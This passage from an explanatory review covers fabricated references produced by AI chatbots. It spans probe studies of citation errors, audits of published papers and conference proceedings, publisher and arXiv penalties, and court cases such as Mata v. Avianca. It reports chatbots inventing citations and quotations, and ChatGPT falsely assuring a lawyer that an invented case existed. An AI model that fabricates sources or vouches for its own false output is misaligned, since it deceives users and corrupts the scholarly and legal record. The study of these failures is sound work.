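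Each probe worked well on the part of the reference it was trained on, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.92. But a probe trained on any one part, such as authors, was almost useless on any other, such as titles, with AUCs from 0.46 to 0.59. So there seems to be no general sign of fabrication for a single probe to detect. A developer would need a separate probe for each part of a reference, and the results give no reason to expect that any would work on extracted values.

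The team also looked for individual neurons (small computing units within the model) whose activity correlated with errors. They found between 30 and 224 for each part of a reference, out of nearly 1.8 million. Switching off the neurons linked to title errors raised the share of correct titles from 76.3 to 82.8 percent, and switching off those linked to author errors raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5 to 23.7 percent. Switching off random neurons made the results worse.

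Each of these gains amounts to about six more correct entries, because every condition covered only about 100 references. Making the title neurons four times as active had a much larger effect, reducing the share of correct titles to 4.7 percent. Chen and colleagues consider this their clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors, but they did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so part of the drop may reflect general disruption to the model. The probes are a more convincing way to detect errors than the neurons, but neither helps someone who has only the chatbot's answer.

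### When agreement misleads

Repetition and agreement are useful because independent guesses rarely coincide. But models are not independent, because they train on much of the same text and many search the same web. Copilot and Gemini both described bixonimania, the invented eye disease, because both had access to text that presented it as real. Someone who used one chatbot to check the other would have become more confident that the disease existed.

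Google Scholar creates a record marked "[CITATION]" when a paper cites a work that it cannot match to a document. Aaron Tay argues in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that these records allow fabricated references to collect citations and look legitimate, and that they can also mislead chatbots with web search. An article on Information Matters similarly argues that a work that doesn't exist can become easy to find because other publications repeat the citation.

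Published errors can also lead models to agree. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for AugMix, a well-known paper on image recognition, in 16 conference papers. They traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions. Models that train on these papers could all repeat it. AugMix is a real paper that readers can still find, but an invented reference could spread in the same way.

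Filtering by agreement between models also favours famous papers. The real references in Naser's test already had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. Keeping only references that several models give would narrow the selection further. A literature review that relied on this filter would contain fewer invented references but miss recent and specialized studies, which are often the reason for doing a review.

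### Choosing what to check first

These signals are most useful for deciding which references to check first. Suppose again, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 references are fabricated, and that a signal flags 70 percent of the fabricated references and 20 percent of the real ones. It would flag 225 references, of which 35 are fabricated. Someone who checked all 225 would find about three times as many fabrications as someone who checked 225 at random. But 15 fabricated references would remain among the other 775, so those are still worth checking if there is time.

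*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) takes this approach for people who grade computing dissertations. It proposes a series of simple checks and divides fabrications into three levels by how serious and how hard to detect they are. Naser suggests running the text classifier first and estimates that this would avoid 40 to 60 percent of database searches. In that proposal, though, the program marks the most suspicious references as probable fabrications without looking them up, so it would reject some real works based on appearance alone. Looking up those references first would be safer.

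Choosing which references to look up first saves little time. Naser's database searches took a median of 1.2 seconds per reference, so a program could look up 1,000 references in about 20 minutes. Setting priorities matters more for work people have to do themselves, such as reading a cited paper to see whether it supports a claim or comparing hundreds of extracted values with the original documents.

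## Audits: fabricated references in published papers

A database lookup takes about a second, so researchers can check the reference lists of millions of published papers. A failed lookup may mean that the cited work doesn't exist, that it is missing from the database, or that the software misread the title. Two large audits handled this ambiguity differently and reached very different totals.

### The rise above the old error rate

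*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. (This is a different team from Zhao, Tang and Qian, who tested how models handle requests for recent work.) The papers came from three preprint servers, arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

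The team searched two databases for each title and found matches for 95.1 percent. It then used a language model to remove entries that didn't look like academic works and to repair badly extracted titles. This left 1.54 percent without a match, which the team looked up on Google Scholar.

Zhao and colleagues did not count every remaining reference as fabricated. Even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a small and fairly steady share of titles had no match, because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. The team took that share as the ordinary error rate and attributed only the increase above it to language models. If 1 percent of titles had no match in 2021 and 1.4 percent in 2025, for example, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.4 percent. The method estimates how many references are hallucinated but cannot identify which ones. These were the estimates for August 2025:

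| Archive | Share of references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The widely quoted total of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 is an extrapolation. The data end in August, and the team assumed the trends continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team checked a 10 percent sample of papers and apparently scaled up the result.

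The estimate also assumes that the ordinary error rate would have stayed the same without language models. If papers now cite more works that databases are slow to index, the method counts those as hallucinations. But arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), which is evidence that language models are involved. The same pattern held for individual papers.

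In other ways the estimate is probably too low. The team compared only titles, so a real title with invented authors passed. It also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented work could pass if it was cited often enough.

Most of the growth came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references had no match, so a few papers full of invented references cannot explain it. Affected papers tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than those of comparable papers. The invented references tended to credit prominent people. When a name on one matched a real researcher, that person had on average 69 percent more publications than authors credited in comparable real references. One would expect this if models fill gaps with the names they have processed most often.

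### Identifiers that lead to another paper

Topaz and colleagues published the second audit as a letter to The Lancet in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team started from identifiers instead of titles. They took 97.1 million references from articles in PubMed Central, retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared the two. If the record didn't match the reference, and the reference got through several filters against false alarms, the team searched four databases for the cited work. They counted the reference as fabricated if the work was in none of the databases, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but the reference gave the wrong identifier.

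The audit flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The system's precision was 91 percent, so roughly 360 of the flagged references may be real. These false positives would not explain the rise unless they had become much more common.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) and other reports describe a 12-fold increase in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026.

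The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, which fits the spread of chatbots in 2023 plus the usual delay before publication. Topaz and colleagues also mention other possible explanations, including changes in which journals the archive covers and paper mills, which are businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts. For example, 11 papers in one surgical journal shared the same two core authors and together contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. In a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, though they credited real urologists and fitted the paper's narrow subject.

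Both audits covered PubMed Central, but their rates differ by a factor of about 27. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had 51 references on average, so a rate of 0.27 percent means about 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 51.3 in the Lancet audit. The Lancet audit excluded references without identifiers, which probably explains much of the gap, and its filters may have removed other made-up references. Its total is therefore closer to a minimum, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate covers more references but depends on the assumption about ordinary errors.

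A smaller analysis fell in between. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, reported in Nature that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI. According to a summary of the analysis, *Tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that don’t exist*, Nature and the company Grounded AI examined more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers and confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of them, about 1.6 percent. If the same share applied to all 7 million or so publications from 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected, but the five publishers may not be typical.

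### One hundred fabrications at NeurIPS

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking references, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported that the scan found hundreds of fabricated references, and they listed 100 that a person had confirmed. They gave the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the result, and the post promotes its checker, but it also explains what is wrong with each listed reference, so anyone can check the list.

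Some of the errors were obvious. One reference credited "Firstname Lastname and Others", another "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang", and several had arXiv numbers ending in XXXX. One paper, on measuring the uncertainty of language models, contained 13 of the 100 fabrications.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the list by each reference's main fault:

| Main fault | References |
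|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 |
| Identifier leads to a different paper | 4 |
| Unfilled placeholder | 2 |
| Plausible title that does not exist | 1 |

The boundaries between these categories are loose. At least six references on GPTZero's list contained unfilled placeholders, but Ansari put only two in that category because each reference could have only one main fault. Ansari also assigned every reference a secondary category, which almost guaranteed what the paper calls a critical finding, that every reference combined at least two kinds of fault. The more useful finding is that 92 percent of the affected papers had only one or two fabrications.

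Ansari traced one of the wholly invented references, an article called "Neuralrgb-d", to an earlier preprint and suggested that a language model had learned it from there. The preprint and the NeurIPS paper both present a method called NFL-BA, so the preprint is probably an earlier version of the same work. A simpler explanation, then, is that the authors may have copied the error from their own preprint, even if a model originally invented the reference.

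### Other conferences, other counts

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing. They selected references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences and compared their titles with those in four databases. They scored the similarity of two titles as 1 − d/m, where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other and m is the length of the longer title. If no database title scored at least 0.9, they checked the reference by hand. They counted it as hallucinated if they found no such work, or if the closest match differed in at least two important details, such as the authors and the venue.

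The audit found 20 affected papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share rose from 0.28 to 2.59 percent, and it was 3.7 percent at EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences. The rise is more convincing than the exact rates, because the method was the same in both years and people confirmed every case. Confirmation was necessary because only 295 of the 2,950 papers that the software flagged contained a hallucinated reference. About 5 percent of papers with a single flagged reference were affected, compared with 77 percent of those with four or more.

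In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem audited the references in papers from four conferences with their own software, RefChecker. They counted references to works that don't exist and references whose author lists were substantially wrong, but ignored wrong years and venues. About one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 contained at least two likely hallucinations. GPTZero listed only about 1 percent of the NeurIPS papers it scanned, even though a single fabrication was enough to include a paper.

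GPTZero published only a selection of cases that people had confirmed, whereas Russinovich and colleagues counted those their software, RefChecker, flagged as likely fabrications. The lower figure is therefore a poor estimate of the true total, and the higher one depends on how often RefChecker is wrong. Software errors can greatly inflate a result, as in the audit of survey papers, where correction lowered the figure from 17 percent to 0.14 percent.

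The reported rate also depends on whether an audit counts references or papers. Suppose a conference publishes 1,000 papers with 40 references each, and 120 of the 40,000 references are fabricated. Then 0.3 percent of the references are fabricated, but 12 percent of the papers are affected if each has one fabricated reference, or 6 percent if each has two. Russinovich and colleagues report that usually less than 1 percent of references were hallucinated, which is compatible with one paper in twenty having two or more hallucinated references.

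The definition of a hallucination can change the count even more. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) studied computing education papers from 2021 to 2026 and examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's data was wrong. Another 188 were acceptable variants. In 225 cases, the author list was wrong, usually because names were missing. One existing classification would count all 225 as hallucinations, although a person could easily leave out two of six authors.

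Denny and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained verifiably false information, such as an invented title or an impossible page range. They found 3 such references in papers from the field's Technical Symposium in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3 percent of the papers contained at least one.

### What reviewers and moderators missed

At least three reviewers evaluated each of the NeurIPS papers, and none of them caught the reference to "Firstname Lastname". This suggests that they hardly looked at the reference lists. Careful reading alone would not have caught the more plausible inventions. Sakai and colleagues point out that most affected papers have only one or two fabricated references among dozens of genuine ones, and that only a reviewer who knows the cited literature well is likely to notice the fabrications.

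Audits of published papers cannot show how many fabrications reviewers caught. The arXiv data are more informative because Zhao and colleagues also had access to 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted ones. But arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8 percent of the hallucinated references still reached the site. Moderators judge whether a manuscript meets scholarly standards and do not systematically check reference lists.

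Journals removed few of the fabricated references in preprints. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because some unmatched references are real works that the databases lack, and journals have no reason to remove those. The figure also leaves out preprints that journals rejected, some perhaps because of their references.

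The most influential tenth of the biomedical journals had clearly lower rates of fabricated references, and the least influential tenth had higher rates, but there was no consistent trend among the journals in between.

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the papers in the Lancet audit by the time it was conducted, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works. Tay mentions an exception, a Springer Nature article that the publisher retracted after reports that 12 of its 14 references did not exist.

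### How an invented work gains a record

In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, was handling a manuscript as a journal editor when he noticed that it cited him for "Education governance and datafication", an article supposedly published in the European Educational Research Journal in 2021 (volume 20, issue 3, pages 279 to 296). Williamson (2026) explains in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that he had published in that journal and written about all three subjects in the title, but had never written that article.

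Williamson searched for the title and found that other papers had cited it too. He followed these citations through Google Scholar and found a growing number of papers that treated the article as real (Digital Humanities Now, 2026). Google Scholar lists cited works even when it cannot find them, so someone who checks the reference there may conclude that the article exists.

The papers that cite the fabricated reference need not have copied it from one another. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes a follow-up analysis in which the same title appears repeatedly, credited to Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. According to the analysis, models combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways, so many authors could independently get the same false reference from a chatbot. This makes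 it harder to treat repeated details as evidence of copying, as Simkin and Roychowdhury did with misprints. If several papers give the same false page numbers, their authors may have copied the reference, or a model may have produced the same numbers each time.

This is probably not an isolated case. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references that appear in Google Scholar but match no real publication had risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives. The problem is older than chatbots, as the Van der Geer article shows, and Aaron Tay discusses another nonexistent paper that had 43 citations. But authors used to need a template or another paper to copy a fake reference from, and now a chatbot can give the same one to any number of them.

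A researcher whose name appears on an invented reference may be the first to notice it. Naddaf and Quill describe how Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, got a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognize the cited work, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Such alerts can't expose references that list only invented authors.

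Some invented authors are credited with documents that can be found online. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports on a study of names that language models use unusually often, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The researchers found 1,655 records under such names on Zenodo, a repository where anyone with a free account can obtain a DOI. The records were attributed to journals that don't exist and had false publication dates. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar indexed work under these names.

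These documents exist, so a reference to one could pass a DOI lookup. But a working DOI shows only that someone registered the document, not that its authors or journal are real. As such records accumulate, checkers will need to look at who published a work as well as whether the database lists it.

### Rejections and bans

Conferences and arXiv have responded with penalties. ICLR, another leading AI conference, announced for 2026 that hallucinated references violate its code of ethics and that it would reject papers containing them without further review. It uses AI-detection software to select papers for closer inspection but acts only if a senior organizer finds concrete evidence. Reviewers who post poor reviews with hallucinated references may also have their own submissions rejected.

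The organizers of ACL 2026 rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted. Software had flagged suspicious references in the final versions, and human experts confirmed that the cited works did not exist. The organizers acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. ACL's leadership later required affected papers to go through the normal resubmission process.

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose manuscripts contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. According to 404 Media, his examples were hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make changes to a summary. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their new work before they can submit it to arXiv.

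In CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, describes the ban as stricter enforcement of existing standards and says that the requirement typically ends after three peer-reviewed submissions. arXiv usually holds all coauthors responsible, except any who were added without their consent. If a collaboration of thousands submits an offending paper, arXiv leaves the collaboration to find and punish the person responsible.

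Critics doubt that the ban will achieve much. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, in Times Higher Education, reports the objection that it can't be enforced. Sigurðsson himself says that detection tools become outdated quickly because models improve and users adapt to arXiv's measures. Another critic told Nature that banned researchers will post their work elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason to let them post it on arXiv, and that platforms need to work together.

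Zhao and colleagues' data end before the ban, so they can't show whether it has reduced fabrications. The ban has not solved arXiv's wider problem with the volume of submissions, which nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026 (Gault, 2026). In October, arXiv limited each researcher to two submissions a month because its volunteer moderators could not keep up.

### A slip or proof of not reading

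The severity of these penalties depends on what a single fabricated reference proves. Dietterich argues that if authors did not check a model's output, readers "can't trust anything in the paper". The blog 4gravitons (2026) calls the ban an obviously good idea. Fortune (2026) reports that even one fabricated reference would in principle be grounds for rejection under long-standing academic norms, because references are meant to show that authors have read the work they cite.

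In a statement to Fortune about GPTZero's findings, the NeurIPS board said that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Jessica (2026) mocks this position in the title of *Machine learning research is not serious research* and asks whether conferences should retract such papers or let their authors correct them. The board's statement is somewhat at odds with NeurIPS's own policy, which, according to GPTZero, treats hallucinated references as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance.

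Sakai and colleagues argue against automatic penalties for a different reason. Authors may get a false reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager, so its presence does not prove that they used a chatbot. They would prefer conferences to agree on preventive measures first, such as tools that authors can run before submitting. ACL's organizers reject this distinction and hold that authors must verify every source, whether a person or a model wrote the reference.

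Much of this dispute comes from treating two kinds of fabricated reference alike. A wholly invented reference proves that the authors did not read the source, because it doesn't exist. But an author may also read a real paper and then ask a chatbot to format the reference, and the chatbot changes the title or the names. AutoSciDACT seems to be an example of this. One of its references was on GPTZero's list, and its authors explained that a mistake had occurred when they generated the reference. They supplied a real article with the same first author but a different title.

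Even a wholly invented reference doesn't show that a paper's experiments or proofs are wrong. Deleting one that supports a passing remark in the introduction doesn't affect the results, but a medical claim has no basis if its only supporting reference is invented. An invented reference also gives readers a reason to check the paper's other references, since some of them may have come from the same chatbot. Zhao and colleagues found weak signs of this, as the real references in affected papers also tended to favour prominent researchers, like the invented ones.

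An editor could ask the authors which work they meant to cite and where it supports the claim. Authors who had read a real paper should be able to answer quickly. Others could search for a suitable paper once asked, so a good answer would not prove that they had read it before writing. But it would give the editor a real source to compare with the claim.

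## Case reports: courts, consultancies, governments and books

In April 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, asked a lawyer for copies of nine court decisions the lawyer had cited. The lawyer sent eight, and ChatGPT had made up six of them. An editor who doubts a reference can make the same request. Individual cases like this can show which checks a fabrication passed and how someone caught it, but not how common fabrications are.

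### Mata v. Avianca

In the case that Castel (2023) describes in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine". Its first answer cited no cases, but when he asked for case law, specific holdings and then more cases, it made them up.

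One of them was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, cited as 925 F.3d 1339, meaning page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, a standard series of printed decisions. The volume is real, but the citation leads to a different case. Varghese in turn cited other decisions that did not exist, as well as a chimeric one, Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, which has the name of a real Supreme Court case that was decided in a different year and on a different question.

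Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca was the first to check it, and he checked only whether it seemed plausible. He testified that he had read it for "a flow" and for large grammatical errors. He did not open any of the cases.

Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases cited in it. They listed seven of the missing cases and said that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. The court then searched and could not find several of the cases either.

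Schwartz had also searched for Varghese without success. He testified that he thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to access, and "never thought it could be made up". His failed search was strong evidence that it was, because a decision supposedly published in the Federal Reporter should be easy to find, though failed searches can have innocent explanations in other cases.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real. It answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. Experiments have since confirmed that a model's approval of its own references is weak evidence that they exist. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His first affidavit suggested that ChatGPT's assurance had misled him before one of the filings. In a later declaration, he said he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions,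 when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel treated the conflict as evidence of bad faith.

When the judge demanded the decisions, the lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. These were much easier to recognize as fake than the citations, because a longer text gives a model more chances to contradict itself. Varghese begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese and then turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese, who couldn't board an overbooked flight. Another invented decision, Petersen v. Iran Air, cites itself as a precedent. By then, Avianca's lawyers had already exposed the cases by searching for them.

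The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake decision. He noted that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. Lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm accidentally included three of the invented cases in the list of authorities in their own brief, then corrected it.

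### Two thousand more decisions

The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. He writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, though it also covers some cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

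eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded a rise in total cases from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in December. In 2026, however, the quarterly figures fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, and the fourth quarter had reached 117 by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

The decline may be partly due to a delay in finding cases. The four figures for 2026 total 1,390, leaving 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. In mid-December 2025, the database contained 690 cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin added about 250 pre-2026 cases after mid-December, though courts may have decided some of them in the last two weeks of that month. The counts for the latest quarters could grow in the same way.

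Courts have mostly responded to fabricated citations by applying lawyers' existing duties. In *Prososki v. Regan*, decided by the Nebraska Supreme Court in March 2026, the husband's lawyer in a divorce case filed a brief full of false citations and quotations. The wife's side exposed them in a motion that included a chart of examples. The lawyer denied using AI and blamed a cracked laptop screen and careless copying from Westlaw. The court held that its existing rules on honesty and competence cover fictitious authorities, whether or not AI produced them. It struck the brief, dismissed the husband's appeal and referred the lawyer for possible discipline.

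The court also published its own chart of 20 problematic authorities, which shows how little an existence check alone would have caught:

| What the court found | Authorities |
|---|---|
| Fictitious case | 4 |
| Incorrect citation | 6 |
| Real case that did not support the claim or contain the quotation | 7 |
| Real statute or court rule with a false quotation | 3 |

Ten of the 20 authorities were real and correctly cited, but the brief misquoted or misused every one of them. Someone who only looked up the citations would have accepted all ten. Fifteen of the 20 entries involved quotations that the court could not find in the source.

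According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the federal court in Nebraska requires every brief to include a certificate stating either that no generative AI was used or that a person verified all the generated text, including the citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

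A lawyer can be punished more severely for lying about the source of an error than for the error itself. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four hallucinated cases and had committed other violations.

A duty to verify citations doesn't help much if lawyers mistakenly believe their software has already verified them. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa describes how lawyers for the insurer State Farm cited nonexistent authorities in eight filings. The lawyer who used the AI tool wrongly thought it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations automatically.

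### Consultants and governments

Consultants' reports, unlike court filings, usually have no opponent with a reason to check them. In July 2025, the Australian government published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of a computer system that helps penalize welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report, which cost about A$440,000, cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte nor the department that commissioned the report caught these fabrications before publication.

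Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title did not fit her field. Deloitte refunded part of its fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a language model. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

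Rudge noticed the problem when he read the report because he knew Crawford's work. To most readers, a book attributed to a real law professor would have looked normal in a report about welfare law.

Hale (2026) reported in TechRadar in June that KPMG, another large consultancy, had published a report on AI that contained many hallucinations. GPTZero, which had also found the fabricated references at NeurIPS, used the case to warn that hallucinated citations were increasing. Its software looks up references, so a search probably uncovered the hallucinations.

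Governments have made the same mistake. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or quasi-official documents, with South Africa as a prominent example.

In May 2025, the White House released the Make America Healthy Again Commission's report on children's health. Reporters at the news site NOTUS looked up its references and found that seven of the cited studies did not appear to exist. They also contacted researchers, including the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the report credited to her. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the references. But some links in the report contained a marker that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, which suggests a chatbot had supplied at least some of the sources.

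### A book that had a fact-checker

In most of these cases, apparently nobody checked the sources before publication. An exception is *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, which Steven Rosenbaum researched using ChatGPT and Claude. He says he marked in his notes which information came from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. The book came out on 12 May 2026. Five days later, The New York Times asked him about several quotations that appeared to be false or misattributed, and he confirmed that AI had hallucinated them.

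The book's errors were of different kinds. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that a quotation attributed to her misrepresented her views. The philosopher Lee McIntyre found several invented words in a quotation attributed to him but said that it still reflected his position. The book also credited a remark from a radio interview with Meredith Broussard to one of her books. That remark has an identifiable source, so a reader can correct the error by citing the interview, whereas the words invented for Barrett must be deleted.

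It is not clear how these quotations got past the fact-checker. Rosenbaum said that the checking worked "incredibly effectively, but not a hundred percent". Kyle Orland of Ars Technica pointed out that fact-checkers are used to assuming that an author has copied direct quotations word for word. Such a checker might confirm that Barrett works on emotions and holds roughly those views without comparing the quoted sentence with anything she wrote. The marks could also have missed some material. In his statement to the Times, Rosenbaum mentioned using AI during editing, and if a chatbot changed a quotation after he had marked his notes, the fact-checker might not have known.

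Fact-checkers know where to look when text is marked as AI-derived, but to catch a false quotation they still have to find the original and compare the words. Rosenbaum himself now suggests that publishers require authors to trace every quotation to its source.

### Who found the fabrications

The table shows who exposed the fabrications in the six best-documented cases, and how:

| Case | Found by | How |
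|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca | Opposing lawyers | Searched for the cases |
| Prososki v. Regan | Opposing side | Compared citations and quotations with real law |
| Deloitte report | Legal researcher | Noticed an unlikely book while reading |
| US children's health report | Reporters | Looked up studies and contacted authors |
| KPMG report | GPTZero | Probably looked up references with software |
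| *The Future of Truth* | Reporters | Questioned quotations; the trigger is unknown |

In three cases, someone discovered the fabrication by trying to open or consult the source, and the same is probably true of the KPMG case. Only the Deloitte case clearly began with someone reading the text and noticing that something was wrong. Even then, Rudge's suspicion depended on what he knew about the supposed author, and it took a search to confirm that the book did not exist.

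Six well-known cases are too few to estimate how often each method works. They also reveal little about how much checking authors and publishers do, because fabrications removed before publication never become public cases. Rosenbaum's fact-checker may have caught many false quotations for each one that was published.

The six cases show that outsiders often find the errors, usually because they have a reason to look. Lawyers want to defeat the other side, reporters want a story and GPTZero wants customers. If nobody outside the client reads a consultant's report closely, the same errors could go unnoticed for years.

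### What the counts leave out

Court databases have a similar bias. Suppose lawyers and people representing themselves each file 100 documents that cite an invented case, and courts mention the problem in 20 of the lawyers' filings and 60 of the others. People representing themselves would then account for three quarters of the filings in a database, although both groups had made the mistake equally often. Nobody knows the detection rates, so the large share of self-represented people in Charlotin's data does not prove that lawyers are more careful.

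The numbers also depend on where researchers can search. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is particularly strong for the United States because court information is more accessible there. In October 2026, the United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in the database, according to the software company Vaquill. Counting rules also differ. The barrister Matthew Lee's British list reached 100 cases that month, but *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

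Measuring a rate requires checking filings whether or not anyone has complained about them. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park did this with millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025.

 

In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), Sobel, Liu and Park report no spike in invalid case citations after chatbots appeared. About 6 percent of citations were defective every year, including before generative AI became common.

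Hallucinated citations may still be present. If they accounted for 0.3 percent of all citations, roughly the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv and PubMed Central, the defective share would rise only from 6 to 6.3 percent, and ordinary variation between years could easily hide that. The three researchers say that hallucinations are very hard to separate from human error at this scale. They argue that the two do not differ in form, and that courts should therefore not treat a citation error differently because AI produced it.

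Even a court that examines a single filing may not learn where an error came from. In State v. Smith, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but she could not explain how the citations got into the filing. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), she said nobody had used generative AI to write that section. The court removed the citations and the related arguments and referred her for possible discipline, without deciding what had caused the error.

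A company that tracks AI failures listed the case as an AI incident, even though its entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial and its own rules exclude judgments that do not establish where false citations came from.

Her denial does not settle the matter either. VinciWorks' *When AI lies* reports that the lawyer in Prososki v. Regan also denied using AI when a judge asked him, then admitted it days later. A lawyer can also pick up a hallucinated case without deliberately using a chatbot. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court in 2026. A Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) traces it to an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Someone who copied a case from such a response could truthfully say they had written the brief without AI.

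## Tests of citation checking

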